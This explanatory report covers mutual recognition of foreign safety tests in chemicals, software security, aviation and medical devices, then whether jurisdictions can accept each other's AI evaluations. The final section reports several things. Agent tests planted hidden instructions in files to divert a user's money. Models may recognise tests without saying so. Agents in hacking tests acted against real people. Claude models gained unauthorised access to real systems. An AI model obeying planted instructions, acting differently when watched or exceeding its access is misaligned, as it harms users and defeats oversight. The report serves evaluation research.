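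The annex on drug factories depended on each side finding the other's whole inspection system equivalent. The FDA decided it had to examine the laws, institutions and practices of every EU country, and it wanted European inspectors to join it in training and on visits. It complained that it had no extra money for this. An FDA official said the agency would not compromise its health mission for the trade balance. Lack of time was not a complete excuse, since Canada assessed the same 15 European systems within its own, shorter transition period.

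Trade officials had negotiated the agreement and heads of government had backed it, but the regulators would be the ones blamed if a badly tested device killed a patient. The text also gave regulators grounds for caution. In the preamble to the agreement, which US trade officials publish as the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the parties said that foreign checks had to offer as much assurance as their own.

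By 2003 the working annexes covered only about a fifth of the trade that the agreement was meant to help. The following year, the European Commission decided to stop seeking such agreements with countries whose rules differed substantially from the EU's, because it had concluded that a political deal could not guarantee the cooperation of an independent agency. It still favored agreements where the rules already matched. A 2004 agreement with the United States on 49 types of marine equipment was easy to conclude because both sides already followed International Maritime Organization rules.

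### The revival of drug inspections

The annex on drug factories was revived after the spread of medicine production around the world gave the FDA a stronger reason to use it. Every inspector the FDA sent to a well-run factory in Germany or Italy was unavailable for a riskier one elsewhere. In 2012 Congress explicitly authorized the agency to rely on inspections by capable foreign governments.

The FDA then checked the European inspectorates one at a time. From 2014 its staff observed the audits that EU countries carry out on each other's inspectorates. The two sides rewrote the annex in January 2017, and it took effect that November with eight EU countries. The FDA added others as it finished assessing them, and by July 2019 it had recognized all 28. Each side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory if it has a reason to.

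The original annex set a single three-year deadline for judging the whole EU. The revised annex let the FDA start with the inspectorates it already trusted, and it saved work for regulators as well as companies. Those changes probably mattered more than political pressure, which was also strong in 1998.

### How much trade recognition creates

Most studies find that agreements on tests increase trade, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The European Commission's *Survey on Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs)* (2023) cites estimates that these agreements raise the value of exports by 15 to 40 percent. The Commission's trade department, which negotiates such agreements, took the range from a brief by the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank. The survey does not explain which studies or methods produced the figures.

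Blyde (2023), in *Your assessment is welcome here*, found that a mutual recognition arrangement on electronics that Mexico made with Canada and the United States raised exports of the products it covered by about 23 percent. Jang, in *How do mutual recognition agreements influence trade?*, used data on 34 countries and 22 manufacturing industries from 1995 to 2009 and found that the effect varied with the type of agreement, the countries and the time since the agreement took effect.

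Older results were mixed. Correia de Brito and colleagues describe a survey of the literature up to 2009, which included three statistical studies of recognition agreements. Two found more trade. The third, on the agreement between Australia and the EU, found no effect, though it measured effects only two or three years after the agreement began. Of the survey's nine studies based on interviews, questionnaires and cases, six reported a clear gain.

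These comparisons may overstate the benefit, because governments are more likely to negotiate with partners whose trade is already growing. Researchers also have little data on how often companies use the agreements or what they save on each test. *Regionalism in Standards*, by Chen and Mattoo, shows that some of the extra trade comes at the expense of other countries when an agreement covers only goods made in the member countries.

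In *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, another ECIPE brief, Guinea, Sharma and colleagues used a model of the world economy to estimate the effect of the EU and the US accepting each other's tests of machinery and electrical equipment. American exports to the EU would rise by between $11 billion and $32.5 billion a year, and European exports to the US by between $13.8 billion and $42.2 billion. These forecasts are weaker evidence than measurements, and the gains follow largely from the model's assumption that the agreement would cut trade costs by 2 to 6 percent. European industry associations commissioned and paid for the study.

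### Does recognition start a race to the bottom?

Germany warned the court in the *Cassis* case that recognition would make the lowest alcohol limit in any member state the standard for all of them. Critics have since generalized this argument, claiming that sellers will choose the jurisdiction with the weakest rules, regulators will weaken their rules to attract sellers, and importing states will be unable to protect themselves. A race to the bottom occurs only if all three claims are true.

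Sellers have a reason to look for weak rules when jurisdictions recognize each other's rules. A foreign manufacturer could import its goods through the Australian state with the lightest requirements and then sell them in all the others. Similarly, people register for an occupation where the requirements are easiest and then transfer to a stricter state, which Australians call "shopping and hopping." The Productivity Commission thought this could damage trust in the schemes, but it found in its draft report that complaints about particular goods and occupations were few and did not point to a systemic problem.

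Recognition of tests gives sellers much less room to shop around than recognition of rules does. The product has to meet the importer's rules wherever it is tested, so a seller can gain only by finding a careless laboratory. The EU guards against this by allowing only one accreditation body per country, which may not make a profit or compete for customers. Laboratories do compete, but they all have to meet the same standard of competence.

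Regulators have more reason to weaken their rules when most of the harm falls on people in other states. Suppose a weaker rule would bring a state $10 million in new business and cause $100 million in injuries across all the states that recognize it. A state with 5 percent of the buyers would bear $5 million of the harm and gain overall, while a state with 20 percent would bear $20 million and lose overall. The temptation is therefore greatest for small jurisdictions that sell mostly to outsiders. Common minimum standards remove this temptation, which is one reason the EU sets safety objectives for machinery and toys instead of leaving them to each country.

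Regulators have resisted recognition much more than they have competed for business. OSHA and the FDA insisted on their own checks, and some Australian regulators ignored laws that required recognition.

Mutual recognition seems more likely to freeze standards in place, a risk TACD warned about, than to start a race. If Ohio raised its toaster requirement from 100 newtons to 150 while recognizing Oregon's rules, only Ohio's manufacturers would have to pay for stronger cords, and they would lobby against the change. TACD was writing about agreements on tests, where the danger is smaller because foreign laboratories can apply the new requirement. Even so, the boat annex shows that an agreement can break down when one side extends its rules.

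The claim that importing states cannot respond is the weakest of the three. European countries can invoke the exceptions in the *Cassis* ruling, and Australian states can suspend recognition for a year. The EU and the United States each kept the right to suspend their obligations under the 1998 agreement. But a government must discover the danger before it can use these safeguards, and it may then have to convince a court or its neighbors. Australian states often banned consumer products without starting the exemption procedure, which made the bans unenforceable, and Australia eventually moved to national bans.

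Governments that adopt mutual recognition protect themselves mainly by deciding, before any goods arrive, how to handle risky products. Australia and New Zealand left medicines and hazardous chemicals out of their scheme, and the EU wrote detailed common rules for its riskiest products.

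## How regulators came to accept foreign safety tests

Australia and New Zealand do not accept each other's rules on hazardous chemicals, but each must accept chemical safety tests from the other's laboratories because both belong to an OECD system that dates from 1981. Regulators of secure software, aircraft and medical devices also rely on work done abroad, even though mistakes in these fields can kill people or expose secrets.

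| Scheme | What members accept | What stays national | Who checks the testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual Acceptance of Data** (chemicals) | Results of laboratory studies | Whether and how people may use the chemical | National inspectors, whom the OECD evaluates |
| **Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement** (secure software and hardware) | Security certificates up to a set level | What to buy, and how to protect classified information | National certification agencies, whose work other members review |
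| **EU-US aviation safety agreement** | Much of the other side's review of a design | Final approval, and the power to ground an aircraft | The aviation authority in the maker's country |
| **Medical Device Single Audit Program** | Audits of manufacturers | Approval of each device | The participating regulators |

### Chemicals: shared data and separate decisions

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide must show regulators how it affects people, animals, water and soil. The tests cost about €21.5 million on average, according to the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*. If every country required its own test methods, the company would have to repeat many of the tests.

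The OECD's council dealt with this in 1981 through a decision on Mutual Acceptance of Data. The OECD explains that such decisions legally bind every member country that does not abstain. A member must accept another member's safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. The guidelines explain how to run tests, such as measuring whether a chemical stunts water plants. Good laboratory practice covers how a laboratory plans, records and stores its work, so that an inspector can trace a reported result back to the original measurements.

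The OECD's *Guidance Document for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019) sets out two further conditions: a national authority must have inspected the laboratory, and the OECD must have evaluated that authority's inspection program. In November 2024, for example, OECD evaluators visited Switzerland and found its program compliant, according to the Swiss Notification Authority.

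If a laboratory in India feeds a new weedkiller to rats and the manufacturer sends the results to regulators in Canada and Japan, those regulators cannot demand a second study just because the first took place in India. India is not an OECD member but has joined the system in full. Canada might still approve the weedkiller while Japan refuses it, because Japanese farmers would spray it on flooded rice fields and it could reach fish.

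Most national authorities inspect each laboratory every two or three years and share the results on a password-protected website, where a regulator that receives a study can look up the laboratory. If something in the study report seems wrong, the regulator can request an audit of that study, even if the laboratory passed its last inspection, and may reject the data if the audit finds serious faults.

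OECD members that have not passed the organization's evaluation must accept other countries' data but cannot require others to accept theirs. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* lists Chile, Iceland and Latvia among them. This imbalance gives governments a reason to set up proper inspections. By 2020 seven non-members had joined the system in full, according to APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*.

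### Agreeing on a method

Agreeing on a safety test can take years. The OECD's *Draft Decision of the Council Supplementing the Decision of the Council* (2006) gives short histories of several test guidelines, including one for a test on duckweed, a small floating plant. Experts at a 1995 workshop saw the need for this test. Laboratories in several countries tried out the method, and 12 countries sent comments on the first draft. Disputes over issues such as the test's length and the container's size lasted until 2004. The guideline reached the OECD's council in March 2006.

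A related test on algae caused a more basic dispute, over whether to measure the average growth rate or the total amount of growth. Two regulators using different measures could disagree about how dangerous a chemical is even if their laboratories had made no mistakes. Suppose untreated algae multiply 16-fold in three days, while algae exposed to the chemical multiply fourfold. The exposed algae end up 75 percent less abundant, but their growth rate is only 50 percent lower, because they double twice while the untreated algae double four times.

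### What the system saves

In 2019, the OECD estimated that its chemical safety program saves governments and industry about €309 million a year after costs. Nearly all of the savings come from avoiding repeated tests, and about two thirds come from pesticides.

The pesticide figure is easy to reconstruct. Companies introduce 11 new pesticides a year and sell each in an average of 3.5 world regions. Testing all 11 once costs €236.5 million. The OECD assumed that without the system, regulators in the other 2.5 regions would reject 35 percent of the data, forcing companies to repeat those tests. The extra cost would be 2.5 × 0.35 × €236.5 million, or about €207 million.

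The 35 percent rejection rate comes from surveys of the companies that benefit. The OECD considers it conservative, because a country that used a different method would probably reject more. If regulators rejected only 10 percent, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million, still several times the program's annual cost of about €8 million. The OECD also estimated that its program spares about 32,700 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals.

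### The LPT allegations

In October 2019 a German television program accused LPT, a large animal-testing laboratory in Hamburg, of fraud. LPT held a good laboratory practice certificate. *Dangerous Confidence in “Good Laboratory Practice”* (2020), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites reports that LPT had falsified studies since 2005. If those reports are right and LPT was inspected at least every three years, inspectors missed the fraud at least four times.

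European regulators used some of LPT's studies, among other evidence, to assess the weedkiller glyphosate. Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, counted 24 of them in its statement *Animal welfare provisions and good laboratory practice* (2020), alongside more than 900 other studies and publications. BfR saw no reason to change the overall assessment. LPT had done none of the long-term studies needed to judge whether glyphosate causes cancer. The Dutch pesticide authority Ctgb (2020) said in a notice that the European assessors would reject LPT's studies if investigators proved fraud or if serious doubts arose. At that point, fraud was only suspected.

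The glyphosate assessment could do without one laboratory's studies because so many other laboratories had tested the chemical. A new pesticide might depend on a single study of each kind, which would make a false result much harder to notice.

### Software security: certificates up to a set level

Governments buy firewalls, smart cards and encrypted drives that they cannot easily test themselves. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluations, a licensed laboratory examines the product, then a national agency reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Agencies in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept each other's certificates. The arrangement had 36 member countries in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. About half of them issue certificates, and the rest only accept them.

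Each certificate traditionally carried an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7. The level shows how closely the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. ISO, the international standards body, labels EAL1 "functionally tested" and EAL2 "structurally tested". At EAL1 the laboratory mainly checks that security functions work as described. At EAL2 it also examines the design, and at EAL4 it looks at source code.

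The arrangement dates from 2000 and originally covered EAL1 to EAL4, as the evaluation company atsec (2012) noted. Members never had to accept certificates above EAL4. They could also decline to recognize a certificate for a product they wanted to use to protect classified information.

In 2014 the members narrowed what they accept. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's federal IT security agency (BSI), explains the new limits. Members recognize a certificate if the laboratory strictly followed a collaborative protection profile, a jointly written set of security requirements for one type of product, such as network devices. Without such a profile, they recognize certificates only up to EAL2, plus an assessment of how the vendor fixes flaws.

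The CCRA Management Committee, which runs the arrangement, had announced this direction two years earlier in its *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012). The members agreed that shared profiles would help produce repeatable and comparable results. Two countries objected to the EAL2 limit.

Gerald Krummeck, who ran atsec's German laboratory, gave a blunter explanation in the company's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012). He thought the committee had failed to establish a common standard for evaluations, and that some countries had stopped trusting others' certificates at the higher levels. A reader replied that cost and delay were the real reasons, because laboratories were evaluating products that vendors no longer sold or supported.

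Krummeck also objected to the remedy, arguing that products differ too much for a checklist. He compared an evaluator to a doctor, who may use a questionnaire but must also notice diseases that are not on it. He wanted evaluators to write down their reasoning so that other experts could challenge it. His laboratory had a commercial interest in expert evaluations, but he was right that a detailed method, though it makes results easier to compare, can miss whatever its writers did not foresee.

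The arrangement has gained members since 2014, but some have become less active. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because its cybersecurity agency thought evaluating single products mattered less than before, and because few British companies wanted certificates. New Zealand stopped in 2021. The other members have tried to keep up with changing technology. Since June 2019 they have archived certificates after five years, and in February 2024 they published their first guidance on evaluating products in the cloud.

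### Aircraft: the Boeing 737 MAX

An aviation authority certifies aircraft designs from its own territory. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's designs, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies Airbus's. An agreement in force since May 2011 spares the two agencies from doing all the work twice. When the FAA has certified a Boeing design, EASA can validate the certificate after examining selected features.

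EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agreement had progressively reduced the agency's involvement in projects the FAA had approved, according to AINonline's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). The FAA had meanwhile left much of its own checking to Boeing employees, so European approval of a Boeing aircraft depended partly on Boeing's own checks.

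Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. EASA grounded the 737 MAX on March 12, 2019, before the FAA did. BloombergQuint's *Europe Says 737 Max Won’t Fly Until Its Design Review Complete* describes this as a break with convention and a sign that trust between the two agencies was breaking down.

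City AM's *Boeing 737 Max* reports that EASA then refused to let the FAA decide on its behalf whether the aircraft could fly again, and demanded a broader, independent design review. About 20 EASA experts worked on the aircraft for around 20 months, according to EASA (2020). That is more than 30 years of staff time if they worked full time. EASA also ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions.

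EASA cleared the 737 MAX in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. It required the same design changes, but unlike the FAA, it let crews silence a false stall warning and barred them from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. At EASA's insistence, Boeing also agreed to make further safety improvements later, as AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX* reports.

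The similar outcome doesn't show that the separate review was unnecessary. The FAA was working under intense scrutiny by then, and EASA could press for changes before either agency had decided. The review also helped restore confidence outside Europe. Fortune (2020) reported that EASA's opinion carried extra weight because the original US certification was flawed.

The agreement survived the crashes, and neither agency began certifying the other's aircraft from scratch. But Ky said that EASA would judge American products more independently.

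### Medical devices: one audit for several regulators

A company that sells heart monitors in five countries may have to show inspectors from each one how it makes and tests its products. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one auditing organization visits the factory and checks it against the requirements of all participating regulators. The FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists five full members: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States.

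The program covers only audits of manufacturers. Each regulator still decides whether a device is safe enough to sell. The FDA may use the audit reports instead of its routine inspections, but it still inspects work covered by its rules on products that emit radiation. The regulators approve the auditing organizations and monitor their work.

Manufacturers were slow to join. Regulators hoped to recruit 330 companies for a pilot that ran from 2014 to 2016, but halfway through they had 45, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Report*. They still judged the pilot a success because it met the criteria they had set for showing that the program could work. Meeting those criteria is weaker evidence that one shared audit finds as many faults as separate national inspections.

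Participation then grew quickly. According to *Remarks by Associate Commissioner Mark Abdoo at the MDSAP Forum* (Abdoo, 2022), the number of registered factories rose from 229 in early 2017 to 6,459 by the third quarter of 2022, by which time auditors had submitted 16,612 audits. Abdoo, an FDA official, attributed part of the growth to Canada, which made the single audit compulsory in 2019 for makers of all but the lowest-risk devices. A company that needed the audit for Canada could then use it in the other four countries at little extra cost.

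The EU is still only an observer. European officials are comparing the program's requirements with EU law and preparing a combined report form, according to the trade association MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026). Britain and South Korea have expressed interest in full membership.

### Accreditation chains

Regulators rarely know the foreign laboratory whose certificate they accept. They rely on a chain of organizations, each of which checks the one below it.

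For example, a Spanish laboratory tests a lamp for sale in Sweden. Spain's national accreditation body has assessed the laboratory against the international standard for testing laboratories and confirmed that it is competent to run that test. Assessors from other countries' accreditation bodies have in turn examined the Spanish body, a process known as *peer evaluation*. The Swedish authorities therefore have grounds to trust the result, though they have never visited the laboratory.

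European Accreditation's *The EA MLA* describes the agreement that connects these bodies, which it calls "checkers of checkers". EU law requires national authorities to accept certificates from laboratories that a member of the agreement has accredited. Similar agreements link accreditation bodies around the world. But in sectors with EU safety rules, authorities accept only certificates from laboratories accredited within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

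Accreditation applies only to specified types of test. A laboratory accredited to test for electric shock hazards might have no experience with radio interference, so a regulator has to check what the accreditation covers. Accreditation also shows only that the laboratory can do the work properly, not that it did so in a particular case.

Peer evaluation has a weakness, which is that no higher authority checks the peers. Assessors who criticize another country's accreditation body may later have their own body evaluated by the same people. The chemicals system has a similar weakness, since the OECD's evaluations also rely on member governments reviewing one another. Market surveillance, in which officials buy and test finished products, can catch some mistakes, but it works better for lamps than for the long-term effects of a pesticide.

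### Conditions that the lasting schemes share

All four schemes are still operating. They have much in common, though some of them depart from the pattern in important ways:

- Members agree on a method before they accept each other's results.
- An outside authority checks the testers.
- Regulators can examine the data behind a result.
- Regulators can refuse a result or reach their own decision about the product.
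- A mistake would cost the members roughly the same.

The test method has to be specific enough for two laboratories to do comparable work. The Common Criteria was a shared standard from the beginning, but laboratories could apply it very differently. Members kept accepting each other's certificates where they had written detailed profiles together, and elsewhere cut recognition back to EAL2.

Aviation was an exception to the pattern of regular checks. EASA became less involved while the FAA seemed reliable, so EASA was less likely to notice if the FAA's work got worse. In chemicals, inspectors kept visiting LPT regularly, but the allegations suggest that routine visits can miss deliberate fraud.

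The Common Criteria is weakest on access to data. Foreign buyers can read a public summary of each evaluation, but the laboratory's detailed report normally stays with the national agency that issued the certificate, which makes it harder for other members to re-examine the work when they doubt a certificate. Chemical regulators, by contrast, can usually read the full study and request an audit.

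The right to refuse varies. A chemical regulator cannot reject a study merely because it is foreign, but can reject one that breaks the agreed rules. The FDA has more freedom, since it may accept shared audits but does not promise to. The Common Criteria's exception for classified information is the broadest, because a member can use it without finding fault with the certificate.

The members' interests are most alike in chemicals and medical devices, where most of the countries are both producers and buyers. In aviation they can diverge. The United States had a major exporter to protect, while passengers on European airlines shared the risk of an FAA mistake. Europe has the same conflict of interest with Airbus, which may help explain why both sides kept the agreement. The difference is clearest in security products. A flaw in an office printer might harm any buyer about equally, but a flaw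 in a device that guards military secrets could harm one country far more than the others.

Legal pressure also helped. The OECD's decision binds its members, EU law obliges authorities to accept accredited certificates, and Canada required manufacturers to use the single audit. The Common Criteria arrangement is voluntary, and it was easier for its members to narrow. But legal obligation was not enough by itself, because the 1998 agreement between the EU and the US was also binding and most of its annexes failed.

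## Accepting another jurisdiction's AI evaluation

Regulators accept foreign chemical studies because the methods are agreed, the testers are inspected and the reports are readable. AI evaluation does not yet fully meet these conditions, but governments have started to run tests together, and outside evaluators already examine models that developers sell in many countries.

### What EU law allows

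The EU AI Act lets the EU accept some foreign assessments, though not assessments of frontier models. EU countries designate *notified bodies*, organizations that check certain products before companies can sell them. Under Article 39 of the Act, a body in another country can do the same work if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements. A Canadian body, for example, would assess an AI system against European rules rather than Canadian ones.

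Recital 127 in the preamble to the EU AI Act calls on the European Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements. As of early December 2026, the EU does not seem to have concluded one for AI.

An agreement would still leave out frontier models, because Article 39 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The chapter on general-purpose models does not use notified bodies, and the Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of those models directly.

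The EU's AI Office can take foreign evaluations into account. The EU's Code of Practice calls for qualified outside evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched and found nobody qualified. It does not appear to require the evaluators to be European.

The code also sets standards for the tests themselves. According to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guidance document by NAAIMES, a network of ten government AI institutes, evaluations under the code must demonstrate three qualities. Internal validity means that the score reflects the model and not a flaw in the test. External validity means that the result holds under real conditions. Reproducibility means that another team following the same procedure would get the same result.

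A developer can submit an American evaluator's report to the AI Office as part of its own evidence, without any agreement between governments. But the AI Office has not promised to accept the report, and it can do its own evaluation of the model.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the network changed its name after a meeting in San Diego, when the UK became its coordinator.

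The network has published three joint exercises. The pilot, in November 2024, tested one openly available model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the next exercise, which tested the safeguards of two openly available models in ten languages. The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. The testers also compared an AI model's grades with people's grades. They recommended trying different grading models, varying the wording of the grader's instructions, and writing those instructions in more than one language.

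The most recent exercise, whose results came out in July 2025, tested *agents*, models that can use tools to carry out a task. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led those on hacking. Singapore's part used 158 tasks, 79 on each risk, mostly adapted from public test collections. The institutes translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two models acted as agents, two others judged what the agents did, and people then checked the judgments.

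The rules for passing depended on the task. If a user asked for a fake passport, the agent passed by refusing. In other tasks, the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent that ignored the hidden instruction passed, and one that refused the whole task failed. An institute that counted every refusal as safe could have given the same model a higher score.

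The testers measured how often the human and AI judges disagreed about whether an agent had passed. If a person thought the agent had completed a fraud and the AI judge thought it had only begun one, both recorded a fail, so the testers counted no disagreement. One of the AI judges graded answers in nine languages, although its developer claimed support only for English.

Other differences came from the test equipment. Some of the original test collections used an AI model to imitate the tools, so the same request could get a different reply each time. To compare languages, the testers replaced these with tools that gave fixed replies. The hacking tests needed separate analyses of how prompt wording and virtual machine bugs affected the results.

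Seah and colleagues treat these lessons about method as more important than the scores. They identify the agents only as Model A and Model B, so an institute that did not take part cannot repeat the tests on the same models.

The exercises show that institutes can run a test together, which requires less trust than relying on a test another institute ran alone. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied what each member did and found that the institutes leading the exercises also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and the tools for them, but no document shows it running a model. The European Commission (2025) reports that its AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests. Adan and colleagues classify this role as carrying out tests that others designed. The United States, home to most frontier developers, is not listed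 as a participant in the last two exercises.

### A shared method with a narrow scope

The guidance NAAIMES published in July 2026 is the network's first agreed set of testing practices. It draws heavily on a draft by the US standards agency NIST, so the United States helped shape the method even though it stayed out of the recent tests. NIST (2026) had said in February that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts.

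The document tells evaluators to decide what they want to measure before testing, score every model the same way, keep complete logs, and report how uncertain their results are. They should adjust their prompts on some of the test items and save the rest for the final score. Otherwise the prompts may work only on the questions used to adjust them.

The NAAIMES document leaves out much of what the state frontier laws are about. It excludes human uplift studies, which compare people working with a model to people working with, say, an internet search. These studies are the most direct test of whether the model gives expert-level help with a weapon. The document also excludes the tests of agents needed to assess unsupervised cyberattacks and the tests of how a model tends to behave needed to assess escapes from human control. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results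 either.

*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the network plans to work on agents next. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says shared practices could later inform formal standards, though AISI does not want to impose requirements on developers. Formal agreement can be slow. The OECD's duckweed test took more than ten years to go from workshop to guideline, and an AI test can become useless much sooner if every leading model scores highly on it.

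### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose institutes in two countries test the same model on dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a protected network. Both countries restrict any model that succeeds on at least 15 percent of the tasks. One institute records 12 successes in 100 tasks and the other records 20, so only the second country restricts the model.

Chance could explain the gap. If a model's true success rate is p and an institute runs n tasks, the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from p, is √(p(1 − p)/n). That gives 3.25 percentage points for the score of 12 and 4 points for the score of 20. The standard error of the difference is √(3.25² + 4²), or about 5.15 points, so the 8-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. Two institutes testing the same model would see a gap at least that large more than one time in ten.

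Neither score is enough to show whether the model is over the threshold. The usual 95 percent range is about 6 to 18 percent for the lower score and 12 to 28 percent for the higher one, and both ranges include the 15 percent threshold. The combined tests give 32 successes in 200 tasks, or 16 percent, with a range of 11 to 21 percent, which also includes the threshold. If the true rate were 12 percent, an institute would need about 450 tasks before its range was likely to lie entirely below the threshold.

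The calculation assumes that each institute drew its own random sample of tasks. If they used the same 100 tasks, chance would produce smaller differences between their results. Suppose the model always succeeds on 6 of the tasks, always fails on 74, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 20. Each institute should then record about 16 successes, and a gap of 8 or more would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. If the institutes found such a gap, they would have good reason to look for a difference in their prompts, their tools or the version of the model they tested.

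The network's guidance can make scores on small tests less precise. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the items to adjust the prompts and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. An institute with 100 tasks might then base its score on 25 of them. At a success rate of 20 percent, the standard error would double from 4 percentage points to 8.

Governments could avoid some conflicts by agreeing in advance on how to treat doubtful results. If two governments both restricted a model unless the whole range lay below 15 percent, both would restrict this one. Developers would face more false alarms, but they could pay for a larger test to narrow the range.

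Disputes over thresholds already happen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, examined Anthropic's claims about models that could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A larger sample might not have settled the matter, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

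### Why scores differ between evaluators

Evaluators find out what a model can do by rewriting prompts, giving it tools and letting it reason for longer, a process they call *capability elicitation*. NAAIMES warns that too little elicitation can hide an ability, while overfitting to the test can exaggerate one.

The number of attempts a model gets can alone change its score greatly. Suppose a model has a 12 percent chance of completing a task on each attempt. If the evaluator allows five attempts and counts a task as solved after one success, the expected score is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47 percent. Two honest evaluators could therefore report 12 percent and 47 percent for the same model. A foreign government can compare such results only if it also receives the evaluation settings.

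The model itself may also vary, since a company that hosts it may compress its weights to save money or limit how much text it can take in at once. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large differences. This is a sensible check for faults, but a weak one for a regulator that wants evidence independent of the developer.

Developers also change models after testing, for example by training them further, loosening their safeguards or connecting them to new tools. An accepted evaluation would have to identify the exact version and safeguards tested, and governments would have to agree on which changes require a new test. Evaluators already carry some conclusions over from older models. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information the company supplied and from what was known about earlier models,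 adding only a few tests of its own.

Keeping test questions secret protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to check. If the questions become public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, which would inflate later scores. Some tests also contain details about weapons or hacking that nobody should publish. The Canadian institute recommends that evaluators state their aims and methods openly but withhold such material, according to AISI. A regulator that has not seen the questions cannot judge whether they measure the danger well. Institutes could let each other's cleared staff read them at a secure site.

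Unlike a chemical in a laboratory test, an AI model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests that it is being evaluated. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but NAAIMES cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists such undetected awareness among the limitations of its own assessment.

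Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening in its pre-release tests. Newer models more often solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A test result that one country accepted a year ago may therefore rest on better evidence than the same test would provide now.

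### Who checks the evaluators

No public authority appears to accredit frontier AI evaluators the way national bodies accredit laboratories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong and should not hold equity in the company they assess. Adan and colleagues add that independent evaluators must be able to run and repeat tests and keep doing so over time. An accreditation body could check that evaluators meet these requirements, but developers currently choose most of their own evaluators.

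Two sets of incidents show what else a jurisdiction would have to check before accepting another's evaluation. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened the controls on internet access, and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

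The other incidents involved an outside company that built tests for Anthropic. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic later found the fourth case.

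Both cases involved capable organizations, and the faults became known because those organizations investigated and published them. An inspector who checked only an evaluator's statistics would have missed them. Internet access can also spoil a score, because a model may look up the answer instead of solving the task. Inspectors would therefore need to examine the test environment and a sample of the transcripts.

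### What outside evaluators can see

Even a competent evaluator depends on what the developer shows it. METR's recent work at Anthropic took place on three different sets of terms.

| Work by METR in 2026 | Evidence | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| **Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release** | 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary |
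| **October review of misalignment risk** | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or remove parts of it |
| **November assessment of AI research** | Internal risk report and extensive other private data | Could remove private information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

The October review concerned *misalignment*, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training, and they judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version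 also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

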